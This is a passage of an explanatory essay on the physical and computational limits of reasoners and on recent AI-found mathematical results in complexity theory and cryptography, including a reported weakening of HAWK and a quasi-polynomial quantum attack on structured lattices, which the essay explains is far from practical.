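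The proof is sound, but its idealisation limits how far it applies to real designers. Suppose an AI system asserts only theorems that Lean has checked. Its developers know its program and trust Lean, so they outrank it on Alexander's scale if they have unlimited time to work out the consequences of what they know. In a human lifetime, they might be unable to find most of its proofs. Similarly, AlphaZero's programmers could in principle have done its calculations by hand, but the program still beat them at chess.

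The assumptions can also fail. Developers today write a training program but do not fully understand the network it produces, and few would claim to know that a language model never outputs a false statement. Alexander describes another exception. If two designers each write half of an agent's program and keep their half secret from the other, neither knows the whole program, and the agent could be at a higher level than both.

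### What fits in the universe

Good was discussing logic and said he was ignoring "such practicalities as cost". He had once argued that a computer's finite internal storage would keep it from reaching some ordinals, but a colleague pointed out that a universal Turing machine needs only one bit of internal storage if its tape is endless. Good admitted that such a machine would be intolerably slow.

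No physical reasoner has unlimited memory. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang, on about 10⁹⁰ bits. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman have argued that the accelerating expansion of the universe also limits how much information any civilisation can process, however long it lasts.

Only finitely many programs fit in a fixed amount of memory, so on any test that scores them all, at least one gets the highest score. There is therefore a best reasoner of any given physical size, even though there is no best computable reasoner overall. A reasoner of fixed size can write and check only a limited number of steps, so it can use only a finite part of an endless domain.

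That part could still be enormous. A blind search could cover only texts of up to about 70 symbols, but 10⁹⁰ bits can store a proof of more than 10⁸⁹ symbols. A vast number of theorems could have proofs between these two lengths that a reasoner could find only by searching more cleverly.

How much cleverness can achieve depends partly on open questions about search. Some puzzles have n yes-or-no unknowns and rules that each involve at most three of them. Trying all the combinations takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time needed by any method that solves all such puzzles grows at least as fast as cⁿ, for some fixed c greater than 1. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof, which it said "re-opens questions" about how fast many tasks could be done (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). A disproof allows for methods that are much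 better but still far too slow for large puzzles.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, which researchers had seen since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP itself. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the new proofs raised it to 96%. If P ≠ NP, there is no fast method for finding every proof, so reasoners have to rely on methods that work for only some kinds of problem, which leaves room to find better ones.

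### Practical uses

As of 9 October, three days after OpenAI published its 372 families of results, Aaronson (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of them. One result was a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. The usual method takes about n log n steps for n measurements. The new method raises the log n factor to a power of about 0.9999999999999. For a billion measurements, this change to the formula saves less than one step in a hundred billion, and any extra overhead would cancel the saving.

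The new method for multiplying tables of numbers is not practical yet either, but it might eventually matter much more. Such multiplication makes up most of the world's computing, according to thezvi.

Aaronson did not think the lack of immediate uses was a good reason to dismiss the results. He expected that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all these papers, some would have practical value. Number theory also had few uses outside mathematics until the 1970s, when cryptographers based the RSA encryption system on it.

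But a harder problem isn't necessarily more valuable. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the partial result of October already had most of the implications for number theory that a full proof of the hypothesis would have. Another example is Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI says its model has written a 1,147-page proof that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense, but the company has not released it. Hindustan Times reports that many physicists think the question has little relevance, because the theory's predictions already match their data.

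The clearest practical effects so far are in cryptography. One of them came before Aaronson's remark, which was only about OpenAI's results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found by its researchers with Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers then withdrew it from the evaluation run by NIST, the American standards agency. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so the benefit was preventing the adoption of a weak scheme.

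On 30 November, Anthropic published a more surprising result about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two American encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices with extra structure. Unreleased Claude models found a way for a quantum computer to solve these problems in time that grows roughly as n to the power log n, where n measures the size of the structure. Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that, if the result is correct, these problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers in the theoretical sense.

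The formula makes the attack look far more dangerous than it is. For n = 256, the size that ML-KEM uses, n to the power log n is about 10¹⁹ with base-2 logarithms, while 2ⁿ is about 10⁷⁷. These figures omit the constants, which are huge. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later update in which Aaronson adds that the computation required also grows exponentially with some power of the lattice's rank, another measure of its size.

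Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) reports that a review group of 21 cryptographers calculated that breaking the encryption in use today would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations. That is about 10¹⁸¹ times Lloyd's estimate for the whole history of the universe. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), it would take a computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, which would need far more atoms than the observable universe contains. At the sizes people use, the new method is much slower than known attacks.

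The result may still affect what engineers do. Anthropic says the result has lowered its long-term confidence in both standards, although it still considers them among the strongest available. Three companion papers increased confidence in a slower alternative. The review group recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. The group also expects people to improve the attack, but does not know whether they can ever make it practical.
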